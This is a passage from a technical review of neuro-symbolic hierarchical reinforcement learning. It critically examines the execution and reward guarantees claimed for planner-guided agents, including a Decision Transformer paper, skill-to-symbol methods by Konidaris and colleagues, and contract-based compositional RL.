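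Illanes and colleagues respond by monitoring the plan as it runs. Their program works backwards from the goal to compute which facts each remaining part of the plan requires. At run time it finds the shortest remaining part whose requirements hold and continues from there. In the two-room grid, an agent that found the door already open would skip to GoToGoal, and one that had lost the key would go back to PickKey if the key was on the floor again. Monitoring clearly improved results in the Minecraft grid with plans that leave the order of some steps open, but the agent still did not settle on high-quality behaviour.

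The planner's model in the Decision Transformer paper has a fault of its own. Where STRIPS also deletes facts, Baheri and Alm print an update that only adds them:

φᵢ₊₁ = φᵢ ∪ eff(oᵢ).

The paper's operators include moves to a given cell. After a move from cell (1,1) to cell (5,5), the printed model therefore contains both At(1,1) and At(5,5), which puts the agent in two places at once. If OpenDoor required the agent to stand beside the door and the agent started there, the planner could send it across the room for the key and apply OpenDoor immediately afterwards, because the model would still contain the fact that the agent is beside the door.

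Planning researchers call this simplification delete relaxation and use it to estimate how far a state is from the goal, because a plan is easier to find when facts never become false. If preconditions only require facts to be true, every real plan is also valid in the relaxed model, so a complete search still finds a plan whenever a real one exists. But some action sequences that are valid in the relaxed model fail in the grid, and a planner that is sound for the relaxed model may return one of them. The code used in the experiments may well delete facts correctly, and the formula may be an error in the write-up. A proof must still start from the printed model, and even the planner's most basic guarantee, that its plans are valid, does not carry over from that model to the grid.

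The designer can partly fix both problems with little effort by restoring the delete lists and making the stopping test stricter, so that φ of the current state must equal the full predicted state. This guarantees that an agent that finishes its plan has reached the goal, provided that φ is correct, but it does not guarantee that the agent will finish.

### From the cheapest plan to the best policy

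Theorem 1 concerns reward. It bounds how far the two-layer agent's expected discounted reward can fall below V*, the value of the best policy in the MDP. The shortfall has three parts:

V* − V(agent) = [V* − V(cheapest plan)] + [V(cheapest plan) − V(chosen plan)] + [V(chosen plan) − V(agent)].

A plan's value here is the value the agent would get if its policies carried out the plan without failing, and the "cheapest" plan is the one with the lowest cost in the planner's model. Baheri and Alm include one term for a planner that returns a plan somewhat worse than the cheapest, and another for failures of the network. Their proof in the May version goes from the chosen plan to the cheapest plan and then directly to the best policy. It leaves out the first bracket, the difference between the cheapest plan and the best policy.

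That difference can be large even when nothing has gone wrong in either layer. Suppose the two-room grid also had a long, always-open corridor from the first room around to the goal, and an operator, GoAround, that took the agent through it. The corridor takes 30 steps, while fetching the key, opening the door and walking to the goal takes 12 in this version of the grid. If each operator has a cost of 1, the planner chooses the corridor, which needs one operator instead of three. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and γ is 0.99, the corridor is worth 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75, and the route through the door is worth 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. The agent therefore falls short of the best policy by about 0.15, even though it follows the lowest-cost plan, the network never fails and both error terms are zero.

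The March version of the theorem allowed for part of this. It assumed that each operator's cost in the model was within δ of its true cost in the MDP, and it added Kδ to the planning error for a plan of K operators. In the corridor example, an operator with a cost of 1 takes 30 steps, so δ would have to be large, and the bound would be true but loose.

Setting each operator's cost to the number of steps it takes would repair this example, but often no single number exists, because the steps depend on where the agent starts and the symbolic state may not record that. Illanes and colleagues give the example of an office robot that has to deliver coffee and mail, where the robot's exact starting position can determine whether the plan is optimal. If the mail and coffee were at opposite ends of a straight hallway, ten cells apart, a robot one cell from the mail would need 11 moves to collect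 both if it took the mail first, and 19 if it took the coffee first. For a robot one cell from the coffee, the numbers would be reversed. The symbolic state is the same in both cases, so the planner returns the same order.

Illanes and colleagues prove which way the inequality runs. If the model is consistent and a plan exists, then

V* ≥ V(free choice among options) ≥ V(partial-order plan) ≥ V(sequential plan),

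where each term is the value of the best policy of its kind. A partial-order plan fixes only the orderings that matter, such as getting the coffee before delivering it, and lets the agent learn the rest. The proof is short. Each restriction removes some policies from consideration, and the best of a smaller set cannot be better than the best of a larger one. The theorem gives no upper limit on the differences, and a limit of that kind is what the proof of Theorem 1 would need.

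In the hardest office task in their experiments, the agent with a partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to settle on behaviour that was typically 10 steps longer than optimal. An agent that could choose freely among the same options needed at least 1.8 million training steps to do as well, and later came within 5 steps of the optimum. Plain Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method with no hierarchy, reached the optimum after 3.85 million training steps. A strict sequence restricts the agent more than a partial-order plan does. In an earlier version of this work, *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues found that an agent that only executed one fixed sequence soon stopped improving.

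Whether an optimal policy even pursues the planner's goal depends on the rewards. Illanes and colleagues give three sufficient conditions:

| Reward | Discount | What an optimal policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Negative at every step until the goal | γ = 1 | Reaches the goal with probability 1, at the lowest expected cost |
| 1 on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | γ < 1 | Reaches the goal with probability 1, in the fewest expected steps |
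| 1 on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | γ = 1 | Makes the probability of reaching the goal as high as possible |

The conditions for negative rewards and for γ < 1 also require that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The claim about the fewest expected steps is correct in an environment without chance, but it can fail when outcomes are random. With γ = 0.9, a route that always takes 10 steps has a value of about 0.39, while one that takes 1 step half of the time and 21 steps otherwise has a value of about 0.56, although it takes 11 steps on average.

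With other combinations, an optimal agent may never reach the goal. If every step carries a penalty of 1 and γ is 0.9, the discounted penalties for wandering forever total only 10, so an optimal agent would rather wander than take a single penalty of 15 to enter the goal. Positive rewards along the way can also keep an agent from finishing, since it may prefer to keep collecting them. Such an agent would count as perfect under Theorem 1, because the theorem measures value and the agent's policy achieves V* without reaching the goal.

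Illanes and colleagues prove that, with a consistent model and suitable rewards, the best plan-following policy reaches the goal with probability 1 if a plan exists. This comes closer to a preserved guarantee than anything in the Decision Transformer paper, but it holds for policies trained to their optimum, and a network trained on a finite set of recorded runs does not reach that optimum. *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* uses a more modest standard of comparison, the optimal hierarchical policy for a known division into sub-goals, and bounds the reward that an agent loses while it learns.

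### What a 5% failure rate does to the bound

In the May version, the part of Theorem 1 that covers the network's failures is

ρB / (1 − γ)²,

where ρ is the failure rate and B limits the loss that a failure causes. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) adds up the errors over time, and the other allows each error to affect everything that comes after it.

Suppose ρ is 0.05 and B is 1. This failure rate is realistic, since an agent that completes a three-operator plan in 82% of runs fails at about 6% of its operators if the failures are spread evenly. The bound is informative only if it is smaller than the largest possible difference between two values. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so two values can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ).

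| γ | Failure term | Largest possible difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, the theorem's bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy is 500, but no agent could fall short by more than 100. The bound is therefore vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing. With B = 1, the failure term is informative only if ρ is smaller than 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.99 means fewer than one failure in a hundred.

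A smaller γ would make the bound useful but the agent unsuited to long tasks. At γ = 0.9, a reward at the fiftieth step counts for less than 0.6% of its full amount, so an agent that maximizes discounted reward has almost no reason to pursue a distant goal. Long tasks are the reason to use a planner, and they need γ near 1.

A cruder argument gives a tighter bound for short plans. If each of K operators fails with probability at most ρ, the chance that any of them fails is at most Kρ. A run with a failure can lose at most the full range of values, 1/(1 − γ), so the expected loss is at most Kρ/(1 − γ). For three operators, ρ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 15 out of a possible 100. The March version of the theorem was looser than the May version because it multiplied the term with the squared denominator by K. For the same plan, with an error of 0.05 per operator, the March bound is 1,500.

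### Bounding the chance that the plan fails

Theorem 2 is closer to what a user would want to know, which is how likely the agent is to fail somewhere in a plan of K operators. In the March version, it concerned accumulated error. Baheri and Alm treated the error at each operator as a random variable and applied Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random variables is likely to stray from its mean. The proof relied on independence, but the theorem did not list it as an assumption. Errors along a plan are usually not independent, because a policy that stops in an awkward place makes the next one more likely to fail.

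The sum was also the wrong quantity for this purpose. Suppose each failure counts as an error of 1 and each of ten operators fails with probability 0.05. The March bound then implies, with 95% confidence, that at most three operators fail. But a single failure may ruin the run, and the chance of no failures is only about 60%.

The May version replaces this with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, which gives an upper limit, with a stated confidence, on a learned classifier's error on new examples, based on its performance on a sample. The bound is tighter with more training examples (m) and looser with a more flexible class of possible classifiers (flexibility is measured by d). It also depends on δ, the permitted probability that the bound is wrong.

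The theorem applies this limit to each operator and then has to combine K operators. The standard tool is the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each operator fails with probability at most ε, the plan therefore fails with probability at most Kε. The final line of the proof in the May version omits the factor K. For d = 10, m = 10,000, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, the printed bound on the probability of failure is about 0.13. Restoring the factor raises the bound to about 1.3, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. A bound of 0.13 for the whole plan would require a limit of 0.013 for each operator.

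The choice d = 10 is also generous, because the usual measures of flexibility grow with the number of weights in a network, and even a small transformer has many thousands. The bound further assumes that the network makes no errors on its training examples. This is an odd assumption for data from random exploration, because the same situation will appear with different actions, and a network can reproduce all of them only by memorising the runs.

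Even a correct and tight PAC bound would bound the wrong probability. The classifier's error is the probability that it picks a different action from the one in the data. The proof uses this number as the probability that the policy fails to carry out its operator, but an operator takes many actions. If a policy had a 1% chance at each of 20 actions of making a mistake it couldn't recover from, it would fail in about 18% of its attempts. The classifier's error can also overstate the failure rate. In an open room there are often two equally good moves, and a policy that always chose the one missing from the data would have a high classification error but still reach every sub-goal.

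A PAC bound of this kind also assumes that the m examples are drawn independently and from the same distribution as the situations the agent will later face. Successive steps of one run are far from independent, because the agent's cell at one step nearly determines its cell at the next. Ten thousand steps from a hundred runs therefore contain much less information than ten thousand independent draws. The distribution differs too, because an agent exploring at random visits different states from one following a plan.

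Testing the finished policy directly would avoid most of these problems, including the dependence on d. If an engineer runs the policy for one operator 527 times without a failure, from independently drawn starting states like those in actual use, they can be 99.5% confident that its failure rate is at most 1%. Doing this for ten operators takes 5,270 runs and gives 95% confidence that the failure rate of the whole plan is at most 10%. Drawing the right starting states is hard because they depend on where the preceding policy stops.

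### What the experiments measure

Baheri and Alm test their agent in two kinds of grid. The simpler one has one key, one door and a goal cell. The harder one has several keys and doors, and items the agent must collect before it reaches the exit. One key may lie behind a door that another key opens. Moves fail at random and leave the agent where it is, but picking up keys and opening doors always succeed. In the simpler grid, φ can read facts about the key and door directly from the state, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when φ misreads an image or a sensor.

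In March the only rival was a decision transformer without a planner, trained on runs from start to goal. The agent with the planner took fewer steps on average and earned more reward. This comparison shows that a plan helps a network of this type, but it cannot show whether the network adds anything to the plan. The May version supplies the missing comparison with an agent that has the same kind of planner and hand-made controllers in place of the network. With moves failing 10% of the time, and with results averaged over five random seeds, the success rates were as follows:

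| Grid | Planner with decision transformer | Planner with hand-made controllers |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one door | 82% | 81% |
| Several keys, doors and items | 62% | 53% |

The abstract describes the method as consistently better than purely symbolic agents. In the simpler grid, the difference is one percentage point. With success rates near 80%, distinguishing that difference from chance would take roughly 12,000 independent test runs per agent. In the harder grid, the difference is nine points, which would take only about 240. Test runs alone are not enough, because retraining a network with a different seed can change its success rate, and five seeds give a rough picture of that variation. The result in the harder grid is still fair evidence that a learned lower layer can be worth having when tasks are long.

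The failures are more informative about the claimed guarantees than the differences are. The agent failed in 18% of runs in the simpler grid and 38% in the harder one. If the planner worked correctly, the agent failed in these runs despite having a valid plan.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the failures, because a failed move only delays the agent by one time step. If a run needed 20 successful moves within 30 steps, and each move had a 10% chance of failing, the agent would run out of time in about one run in 10,000. For nearly a fifth of runs to fail, the time limit would have to be very tight, or something else would have to go wrong.

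The hand-made controllers and the network failed about equally often in the simpler grid (19% and 18% of runs), which suggests a shared cause. One candidate is a trap in the grids, where an agent that steps into the cell of a locked door without the key cannot leave. No operator represents this trap, so a policy may enter it even while following a valid plan. Searching for a new plan then does not help, because the key is still on the floor and the door is still locked. The planner would again begin with PickKey, which the agent can no longer carry out. The success rates don't distinguish failures caused by the trap, the time limit, or a policy that wandered. Counting failures by operator and final cell would separate these causes, and the two-layer design makes this easy because the current operator is always known.

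That is an advantage over a single network that maps states to actions, and it doesn't depend on either theorem. A designer can also retrain the lower layer without changing the planner, or add an operator without retraining everything else. Others have built similar agents. *Toward Deployable Multi-Robot Collaboration via a Symbolically-Guided Decision Transformer* (2025) uses sub-goals from a symbolic planner to direct a decision transformer that controls several robots handling objects. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which a planner computes a route that is optimal, again only within the graph of symbolic states, and a learned policy then pursues the first sub-goal until it succeeds or fails.

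*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) credits Baheri and Alm with separating the logically coherent ordering of operators from reactive control. The evidence in their Decision Transformer paper supports this description, which does not mention preserved guarantees.

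## Building the symbols from the skills

In the agents described so far, a designer writes the symbols first, and the policies then have to match them. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2014) instead takes an agent's skills as given and derives from them the symbols that a planner needs. The skills are options, each with its own policy and entry set.

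*From Skills to Symbols* (2018) begins with a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The robot may be a marker in a small grid, a marker in a much larger grid, or a real machine with cameras and motors. If it already has skills for approaching the key, approaching the lock, picking up the key and using it, four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is beside the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The skills are much harder to build for the real machine, but once they exist, the planning problem is the same.

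### Which symbols a planner needs

Konidaris and colleagues ask which symbols a planner needs to decide whether a given sequence of skills is certain to run to the end. Each symbol stands for a set of low-level states. The planner needs symbols for the entry set I(o) of each skill o and for the image Im(X, o), which contains every state where the agent may end up after running o from some state in X.

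To test the plan o₁, o₂, …, oₙ from a set Z₀ of possible starting states, a program proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that Z₀ lies entirely inside I(o₁).
2. It computes Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁) and checks that Z₁ lies entirely inside I(o₂).
3. It continues in this way until it has checked the last skill.

The goal counts as one more skill, which does nothing and has the goal states as its entry set. A plan that passes every check, including the one for this skill, therefore reaches the goal with probability 1.

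In the two-room grid, Z₀ contains one state, with the agent in its corner, the key on the floor and the door locked. This state is in the entry set of PickKey. Its image under PickKey is the state "cell (5,5), key held, door locked", and the next check is whether OpenDoor can run from there. If the policy for OpenDoor works only from cells next to the door, the check fails. This fault did not show up with hand-written symbols, but it does here because the precondition of OpenDoor is the entry set of its actual policy.

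The two kinds of set are sufficient because the procedure uses nothing else. They are also necessary for any method that has to be right in every environment, because a plan passes the checks if and only if it is certain to run, so any other correct test has to give the same answers. Konidaris and colleagues add that a different test may work in a particular environment, for instance if every skill sets flags that list which skills can run next. But for any such test, an adversary could construct an environment in which it gives a wrong answer.

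Of the five properties a guarantee may cover, this result guarantees goal reaching, because its conclusion is about low-level states. It does not guarantee safety, because the sets omit the states in between.

### Skills that end in the same place

Images can be arbitrarily hard to describe. If a skill led from each starting state to its own unrelated end state, the only description would be a list of all the pairs. Konidaris and colleagues therefore concentrate on subgoal options, whose end state does not depend on where they began. The effect set of a skill, Effect(o), contains every state where it may end after starting anywhere in its entry set. For a subgoal option, the image is always the whole effect set:

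Im(X, o) = Effect(o) for every X inside I(o).

A weaker condition is enough for planning, namely that using the effect set in place of the image never changes the result of a check. Suppose a hand moves to a button and stops slightly to the left or right of the button, depending on the direction it came from. The end state depends on the start state, but this doesn't matter if the hand can press the button from either side.

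Under either condition, a program can do all the checking in advance. It draws a plan graph with one node for each skill and an arrow from oᵢ to oⱼ if Effect(oᵢ) lies entirely inside I(oⱼ). For n skills, this takes 2n symbols and about n² comparisons. Planning then means finding a path through the graph. The agent no longer needs the low-level sets, but it can plan only for goals that contain a whole effect set. For example, it could not plan to reach a corner of the grid if no skill reliably ended there.

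Two variants cover skills that don't fit this definition:

- An abstract subgoal option brings some variables to a fixed result and leaves the rest unchanged. PickKey changes the agent's cell and whether it holds the key, but a lamp in the second room stays as it was.
- A partitioned subgoal option becomes a subgoal option once its entry set is split into parts. "Walk through the door you are facing" ends in different rooms, but each door taken separately leads to one room.

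Abstract subgoal options can be translated into STRIPS operators, because what each skill changes and leaves alone can be written as add and delete lists. Konidaris and colleagues give an algorithm for this and test it in a simulated playroom, where an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker among a light switch, a bell, a ball, two buttons and a toy monkey. The agent has 20 skills and perceives the room as 33 numbers. The algorithm derives 20 symbols from entry and effect sets that the researchers wrote by hand. A standard planner then finds a 13-step plan for making the monkey cry out in under three milliseconds. The plan works from every arrangement of the room in which the light and music are off and the monkey is quiet.

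Konidaris (2015) also proposes repeating the process. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* describes a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. The robot starts with five skills, merges "pregrasp" and "grasp" because the second always follows the first, and ends with a single skill, "swap apple", and two symbols for where the apple is. The hierarchy keeps the downward refinement property that Bacchus and Yang defined, since every high-level action is a policy that the robot can run.

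### From yes or no to a probability

Real skills sometimes fail, and a test that accepts only certain success would reject nearly every plan. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2015), in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, therefore replace the sets with probabilities. Pre(o, s) is the probability that skill o can run from state s, and Eff(o)(s) describes how likely o is to end in s. For subgoal options, the probability that oⱼ can run immediately after oᵢ is, in the notation of Andersen and Konidaris (2017), in *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations*,

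G(oᵢ, oⱼ) = ∫ Pre(oⱼ, s) Eff(oᵢ)(s) ds.

In the grid, the integral is a sum over states. Suppose the PickKey policy usually stops on the key's cell, sometimes drifts one cell further, and sometimes runs out of time without the key. Suppose also that the agent has rarely tried OpenDoor from the neighbouring cell, and its estimate of whether OpenDoor works from there is uncertain.

| Where PickKey ends | Eff(PickKey) | Pre(OpenDoor) | Product |
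|---|---|---|---|
| On the key's cell, key held | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| One cell further, key held | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Anywhere, without the key | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to G(PickKey, OpenDoor) = 0.8. If GoToGoal can follow OpenDoor with probability 0.9 and ends on the goal cell with probability 0.95, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%.

The 0.5 in the table measures the agent's uncertainty about whether OpenDoor can run from the neighbouring cell, unlike the figures for PickKey, which measure how often something happens. OpenDoor either can or cannot run from there. If PickKey always stopped in the same cell in this room, the true probability for that cell would be 0 or 1, and only more trials could show which.

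### When the starting point matters

The formula for G uses one distribution of end states for each skill, whatever came before it. Without the subgoal property, the result can be completely wrong. Suppose a robot has a skill GoToTable, which ends at the left end of a table if the robot comes from the west and at the right end if it comes from the east. During training, half of the runs started on each side. The next skill, PressSwitch, works only from the left end. The formula gives

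G(GoToTable, PressSwitch) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

If the plan's previous skill always leaves the robot in the east, GoToTable always ends on the right, and the plan's true probability of success is 0. A plan that approaches from the west has a true probability of 1, but the predicted probability is 0.5 for both. More training doesn't help, because the estimate is already the correct average over the training runs. A planner could therefore choose the plan that always fails over one that works 40% of the time.

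In the set-based plan graph, the effect set of GoToTable contains both ends of the table, so it does not lie inside the entry set of PressSwitch and there is no arrow between the two skills. This rules out the plan from the west, which would have worked, as well as the plan from the east. An effect set always contains the image, so if the sets are correct, every path in the graph is a plan that runs. Without the subgoal property, the planner loses completeness but still never returns a plan that fails.

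The probabilistic condition is also harder to satisfy. If GoToTable ended on the left in 90% of runs from the west and 10% of runs from the east, the possible end states would be the same from either side, so the set-based condition would hold. The probabilistic condition would fail because the probabilities would depend on the start.

Splitting the skill into "GoToTable from the west" and "GoToTable from the east" fixes this, giving probabilities of 1 and 0. Konidaris and colleagues have a procedure that finds such splits in recorded runs. It clusters the end states and compares the starting states that led to each cluster. If the starting states differ, it treats the clusters as separate skills, and if they overlap substantially, it treats the outcome as random. In the Treasure Game, a simulated maze with ladders, doors and a key, the procedure turned nine skills into 39. For example, jumping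 left from beside a certain block always landed the agent on the block, whereas jumping left from on top of it landed the agent on a ledge about 53% of the time and on the floor otherwise.

A skill can be split by outcome only if the recorded state contains whatever determines the outcome. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2019) give an example in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* with a robot that perceives only nearby walls and windows. Its skill Inward takes it from a dead end to a junction, and the corridor determines which junction it reaches. All the dead ends look the same to the robot, so the learned model predicts each kind of junction with probability 0.5, although none of the robot's skills has random outcomes. James and colleagues correct this by adding labels that record the robot's location in the building.

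Later systems rely on versions of the same assumption. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2024) describes a robot that practises its skills to raise its chance of completing plans. The robot multiplies the success rates of the skills in a plan, which requires each rate to be the same from every state in the skill's entry set. The paper calls this a strong assumption and gives a case that violates it, in which a robot's grasp on an object affects its chance of placing it.

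### Learning the sets from data

The theorems assume that the entry sets, effect sets and probabilities are correct. A learned policy comes with none of these, so the agent has to estimate them by running its skills and recording what happens. In the playroom, Konidaris and colleagues collected 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each set and fitted decision trees to them. The hand must be within 0.05 units of a button to press it, and the skill that moves the hand stops within that same distance. In one learned entry set, however, the limit on one side was about 0.046. An effect set that extends to 0.05 does not fit inside that entry set, so a program that compared the two would find no arrow and reject a plan that works.

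Errors in the other direction are more serious. If a learned entry set is too large or a learned effect set too small, the graph gains an arrow that should not exist, and the planner may return a plan that fails. Effect sets are especially likely to be too small because rare outcomes may not appear in the data. If a skill ends somewhere unusual in 1% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that 50 recorded runs include no such case.

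Small errors do less damage in the probabilistic version, because a slightly wrong boundary changes a probability a little instead of deleting an arrow. For the Treasure Game, the agent ran 4,000 randomly chosen skills and estimated each probability from the results. Some estimates were very good, such as 0.795 for a handle that turns with probability 0.8. However, when the estimated chance that a skill could run was above 95%, the program rounded it up to 100%. The shortest plan for the game has 42 skills. If each had a 96% chance of being able to run, the model would treat them all as certain to run, but the chance that all of them could run would be only 18%.

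How an agent explores determines which symbols it can form. Andersen and Konidaris found that agents exploring the game at random, or always choosing the skill they had tried least, had not obtained the treasure after 200 skill executions, so they had no data from which to form a symbol for holding it. An agent that chose skills to reduce its model's uncertainty needed a third to half as many executions to observe the same number of transitions.

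The translation into operators can introduce its own errors. Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, tested it on a simulated robot that lights bulbs by touching them, using data only from skills that no longer failed. One skill always lit bulbs 1 and 2. The decision tree for its effect set could identify the result from bulb 1 alone, so it left out bulb 2. The program had a record that the skill changed bulb 2 but no record that bulb 2 was on afterwards, so it wrote an operator that switches bulb 2 off. A tighter description of the effect set corrected this error.

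In another test, bulb 1 could light only while bulb 2 was off, and the robot had no skill for switching bulbs off. The program creates symbols only from the effects of skills, so it had no symbol for "bulb 2 is off" and could not express this precondition with either way of describing the sets. If a planner uses the operator for lighting bulb 1 without this precondition, it will accept lighting bulb 2 and then bulb 1 as a valid plan, even though bulb 1 cannot light once bulb 2 is on.

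### Comparing predictions with what happened

James and colleagues checked predicted plan success against plans known to be good. In one test environment, a rod slides along a track, turns up or down, and must get past blocks. They generated ten layouts, and for each chose 100 goal states and found the optimal two-skill plan for each goal. They then used the learned model to estimate each plan's probability of success, which is the probability that the first skill could start multiplied by the probability that the second could start where the first ended. They kept adding data until the average estimate exceeded 0.75. They repeated the test on ten levels of the Treasure Game.

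| Environment | Samples for an early task | Samples for later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rod and blocks | about 600 | about 330 after two tasks |
| Treasure Game | about 1,600 | about 900 after four tasks, 700 after seven |

The numbers fall because the agent reuses what it learned in earlier tasks. The design tests the predictions in only one direction because every plan in it was good, so a model that assigned probability 1 to every sequence of skills would have passed without any data. The estimate also leaves out where the second skill ends. A threshold of 0.75 for two skills corresponds to about 0.87 for each, and at that rate a 42-skill plan would have an estimated chance of about 0.2%.

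A fairer test would include bad plans, run each plan many times, and compare the results with the prediction for that plan. If half of the test plans that use GoToTable approached from the west and half from the east, about 50% would succeed overall, as predicted, but ten runs of any one of them would give either ten successes or none.

The physical robot in *From Skills to Symbols* shows how data errors enter such predictions. It moved a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler, and learned its model from 167 skill executions. In one of 13 attempts to open the cooler, the robot pushed too hard and the lid bounced shut, which the model correctly recorded as a failure rate of about 8%. The model also gave driving to the cupboard a 4% chance of flipping a light switch. This never happened, and the false outcome came from a compression error in a single recorded transition.

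Multiplying the learned probabilities along the robot's plan for moving the bottle to the cupboard gives an estimated success rate of a little under one half, partly because of such errors. The robot carried out this plan and one other. But it chose its next skill afresh after every step and could repeat one that had failed, so the two demonstrations provide little evidence of whether the estimate was right.

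### Recent work on learned predicates and operators

The closest thing to an execution guarantee in recent work on learned symbols is a theorem in *SkillWrapper* (2025), which invents predicates (facts that can apply to different objects) for a robot's existing skills. According to the theorem, any correct model the method learns is sound and complete. Completeness here means that every sequence of skills that reaches the goal has a counterpart in the model. In the proof of soundness, correctness ensures that each skill starts from a state in its entry set and therefore succeeds.

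This statement is about execution, unlike most theorems about planners. But it assumes correctness, just as Lifschitz's theorem assumes that the operator descriptions are sound, and sampled runs cannot establish that correctness. The theorem does show an engineer what to test, namely whether each learned precondition ever holds in a state from which the skill fails.

Other researchers start with the symbols and then train the skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) trains skills to achieve given predicates, and it advises against relying on the subgoal condition. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) also learns the predicates, from demonstrations, and then trains neural skills to carry out the resulting plans. The skills do not yet exist when the program chooses its predicates, so they have no entry or effect sets. The necessity and sufficiency result therefore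 cannot justify the choice, and the trained skills have to match the symbols, as in Baheri and Alm's agent.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) separates symbolic correctness from execution. Its method searches for a sequence of skills that maximizes the product of two probabilities: that the sequence satisfies the user's instruction, and that every skill in it succeeds from the current state. A sequence can score well on the instruction and still fail because the arm cannot reach an object or because of how the objects are arranged. The chance of success also depends on the settings passed to each skill, such as where to grasp, so the same symbolic plan can be likely to work with some settings and impossible with others.

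## Contracts between learned subsystems

In the work on learned symbols, a program measures where existing skills can start and end. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) instead sets requirements for the skills before any training. A designer fixes where each skill must be able to start and where it must end, and a program works out how often it has to succeed. An earlier version, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), covers agents that observe the full low-level state, and the 2023 version adds agents that see only camera images.

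### What a contract contains

A subsystem is an option with an entry set, an exit set, a time limit T and a policy. Its contract requires that, from every state in the entry set, the policy reach the exit set within T steps with probability at least p. If time runs out, the subsystem has failed and the whole run ends.

Neary and colleagues call a collection of subsystems composable if each exit set lies either wholly inside or wholly outside every entry set. Suppose PickKey's exit set in the two-room grid contains two states. The agent holds the key in both, but in the first it is on the key's original cell and in the second it is one cell further on. If OpenDoor's entry set contains only the first state, the subsystems are not composable, because a successful PickKey may or may not leave the agent where OpenDoor can start. The designer can remove the second state from PickKey's exit set,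 so that stopping there no longer counts as success, or add it to OpenDoor's entry set and train OpenDoor from that state too.

When the condition holds, the planner can determine after each success which subsystems can run next, wherever in the exit set the agent has stopped. It needs only a signal that the current subtask has finished and doesn't have to read the low-level state through φ. The end state can also depend on the starting state, so the skills don't have to be subgoal options.

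The planner works with a small Markov decision process, the high-level model. Apart from a goal state and a failure state, each of its states is a group of low-level states that belong to exactly the same entry sets. Running subsystem c leads with probability p_c to the group that contains its exit set, and otherwise to the failure state. A program can set the parameters p_c to required probabilities before training and to measured ones afterwards.

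### Why the model's prediction is a lower bound

By Theorem 1, if every policy meets its contract from every state in its entry set, then under any high-level plan the probability of reaching the goal in the real environment is at least as high as in this model.

For a fixed sequence of subsystems, the proof takes one line per step. Let q_k be the probability that the first k subsystems all succeed, let α(s) be the probability that the agent is then in state s, given those successes, and let σ(s) be the probability that the next subsystem succeeds from s. Then

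q_{k+1} = q_k × Σ α(s) σ(s) ≥ q_k × p_{k+1}.

By composability, every state where the agent can stop lies in the next entry set, so every σ(s) in the sum is at least p_{k+1}, and their weighted average is too. Repeating this step gives a success probability of at least p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K. If the plan chooses among subsystems at random, the same argument applies to each route to the goal, and the probabilities of the routes add up. With contracts of 0.97 for PickKey and 0.99 each for OpenDoor and GoToGoal, the agent reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95.

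The proof allows failures at different steps to be dependent, whereas the March version of Baheri and Alm's second theorem assumed they were independent. If a policy stops in an awkward state, the contract already allows for it as long as that state is in the next policy's entry set. The proof does assume that each policy bases its actions only on what it has observed since it started, so if a network carries over memory from the previous subtask, that memory must be counted as part of the entry state.

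This theorem guarantees reaching the goal with a stated probability, one of the five properties a formal guarantee can cover. It also covers safety when a violation ends the run. In Neary and colleagues' experiments, touching lava fails the task, so an agent that reaches its goal with probability 0.95 touches lava in at most 5% of runs.

### Dividing a requirement among subsystems

A user usually has a requirement for the whole task, such as success with probability 0.95. Neary and colleagues compute the contracts from it by choosing the values p_c with the smallest sum that lets some high-level plan reach the goal with probability 0.95. For a route of four subsystems, the smallest sum comes from equal values of 0.95^(1/4), or about 0.987. Subsystems off the route get a requirement of 0 and need no training. A route of five would need five values near 0.99, which have a larger sum, so the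 method initially tends to choose routes with few subsystems.

The contracts then change as training shows what the policies can do:

1. The program picks the subsystem with the largest gap between its required and its measured success rate, and trains it for a fixed number of steps.
2. It runs the new policy 300 times to measure its success rate.
3. It computes the contracts again, never asking for less than a policy has already achieved. If a policy has used up its training budget, its latest measured rate also becomes an upper limit on its contract.
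4. It stops when the predicted success of the best plan exceeds 0.95, or when no choice of contracts can reach 0.95.

The requirement for the whole task stays the same. If a policy falls short, the program raises the requirements for the others or changes the route.

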